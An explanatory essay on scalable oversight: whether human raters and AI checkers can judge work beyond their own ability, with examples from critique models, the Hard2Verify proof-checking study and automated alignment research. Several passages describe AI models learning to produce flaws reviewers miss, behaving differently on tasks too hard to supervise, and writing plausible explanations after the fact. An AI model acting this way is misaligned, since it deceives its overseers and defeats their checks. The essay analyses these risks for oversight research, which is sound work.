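Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that selecting for approval also concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 20 have a flaw that raters catch 90% of the time, and five have a flaw that they catch 10% of the time. If developers discard every answer in which raters catch a flaw, an average of two answers with the first flaw and 4.5 with the second remain. Judging has reduced the share of flawed answers from 25% to 8%, but raters who could catch 74% of the original flaws would catch only about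 35% of those that remain. If the model then learns from the answers that passed, it may produce more of the flaws that raters miss.

### Checking a flaw that someone else has found

A rater who misses flaws may still be able to confirm them when they are pointed out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) gives the example of a model that writes an entire program. A person who reads it will probably overlook some bugs. But if a second model reports that a certain input makes a certain line do the wrong thing, the person only has to check that report, which is much easier than finding the bug.

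OpenAI tested this in 2022 with a model that wrote critiques of summaries. Leike (2022) reports in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people found 50% more flaws with the model's help than alone. The size of the effect surprised Leike, because summaries aren't hard for people to judge and the model was no better at judging them. One explanation Leike offers is that the raters had not been very careful. If so, the critiques partly made up for a lack of effort, and the result is weaker evidence that critiques help people find flaws they would miss even when careful.

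To measure such help on harder tasks, Leike proposes taking a real answer and planting a subtle flaw in it. Evaluators see either the original or the flawed version, some with an AI assistant and some without, and the researchers count how many find the flaw. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an assistant may learn to notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the mistakes models make naturally.

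Leike would then proceed in levels. People train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. At each level, people have to know whether they can trust the assistant, which Leike considers an open problem. A model might also recognize which tasks are too hard for its supervisors to judge and behave differently on those.

This plan rests on Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. People who could never build a smartphone can tell which of two they prefer. But Leike also points out that shops sell many poor nutritional supplements, because customers would need a laboratory to find out what is in them. Training against weak judges resembles this market, in which sellers compete for customers' approval but competition doesn't produce quality that customers can't see.

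Leike's figures on academic research are also less encouraging than they seem. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. The reviews do contain real information, but agreement was only 14.5 percentage points above that chance level.

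Later work has not extended the early success far. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on methods for supervising hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success, but made little progress. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they could test, those with known answers, don't benefit from reasoning.

Critiques may help less with such tasks for a simpler reason, which is that they are harder to check. If a critic reports that a letter to a landlord cites a repealed law, the rater can look it up. If the critic reports that the letter's tone may annoy the landlord, the rater has to decide whether that is true, which is much the same judgment the rater had to make without the critique.

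### Models as checkers of proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI assistants find flaws in mathematical solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models at the time, attempted 80 problems from recent competitions. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps in the solutions as correct or incorrect, counting a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake.

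When the three models checked their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

That comparison sets a low bar. A checker that approves every step will be right about exactly the steps that are correct, so its verification rate will equal the solver's success rate. A model therefore only has to do a little better than blind approval to show a gap. It is more informative to look separately at how many correct steps a checker accepts and how many incorrect ones it catches, which can be worked out from the paper's summary scores:

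| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | All steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% |

The best checkers were clearly useful, and current models are much stronger. But the weaker checkers approved nearly everything, and the checkers' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve such problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need a certain level of solving ability before it can verify at all. Kruger and Dunning made a similar argument about people. Gemini 2.5 Pro also caught fewer of its own mistakes than of the other models' mistakes, which is a problem for any plan that has a model criticize its own work.

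### When no person has to judge the steps

Pandit and colleagues' example of a solution that is hard to verify was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They reasoned that someone would have to check every step rigorously. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

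A person who read one line of the proof every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years to finish. Nobody has to read it all, because the checker accepts only steps that follow from the rules, however persuasive a faulty step might look. People still have to judge whether the formal statement at the top expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short compared with the proof. Leike suggested in 2022 that a theorem-proving system would be a fairly safe way to get useful research from AI, for much the same reason.

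Such a checker needs an exact statement of what counts as success and rules for which steps are allowed. Most of what people ask of an assistant has neither. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of language-model use is open-ended, such as advice, explanation and creative writing. Software can check some details of these answers, but a person or another model still has to judge the rest.

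### Could people tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one?

The dispute over whether people can judge work above their own level is sharpest in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike wants AI to do much of this research while people judge the results. In *alignment mvp* (2022), Leike reports finding it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one.

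Critics reply that this is the wrong comparison because Leike was judging ideas from colleagues who were trying to be right. A system trained on reviewers' approval will also find proposals that fool the reviewers, and they argue that evaluating proposals is then no longer easier than generating them. Leike accepts that AI would have an incentive to make proposals that look good but contain deep flaws, and that people would need help to find the flaws.

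Some critics support the objection with a counting argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ of all possible ten-page documents would look like good proposals to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. Then a document chosen at random from those that look good has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, and choosing the most impressive ones doesn't improve the odds.

The usual answer is that the same count applies to people's proposals, yet people sometimes write good ones, because neither people nor models choose documents at random. The share of accepted proposals that are sound depends on how often the author produces sound work and how well reviewers filter out the rest. Suppose 1% of proposals are sound, and reviewers accept 80% of those. If they also accept 5% of the unsound ones, 14% of the accepted proposals will be sound. If they accept only 0.5% of the unsound ones, the figure rises to 62%, so better reviewing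 can help a great deal even when it is imperfect. But if training teaches the model to get 40% of unsound proposals past the reviewers, only 2% of the accepted ones will be sound.

The critics also reply that human authors know how they reached their conclusions and can often explain it to others. Reviewers can then judge the reasoning as well as the result. An AI system might reach a proposal in a quite different way and write a plausible, human-sounding explanation afterwards.

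Leike argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human research would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince others that it worked. The critics think people are more likely to be convinced too easily. They point to ciphers, which can look secure for years before someone finds an attack. One critic roughly guesses that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognize a good cipher. If that is right, judging looks easy only after a field has spent years learning what to look for, and alignment research is still a young field.

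One proposed compromise is to train models to imitate good human researchers instead of rewarding them for reviewers' approval. Training by imitation doesn't reward a model for finding its reviewers' blind spots. Demonstrations have this advantage on other tasks too, but relying on them gives up the improvement that selecting better outputs can bring.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and would use its results to help with the more conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that experiments will settle enough. Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they have to test it in artificial situations and judge how much the results mean. In physics, later experiments usually expose such misjudgments, but here the error might be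 discovered only after the system was in use.

Leike is now more optimistic than in 2022, partly because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times to make up for the models' poor judgment about research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI models doing research may share weights and training data, which makes their errors more alike than those of separate human teams. Ten copies of a model could then make the same mistake, and a reviewer would see ten matching results.
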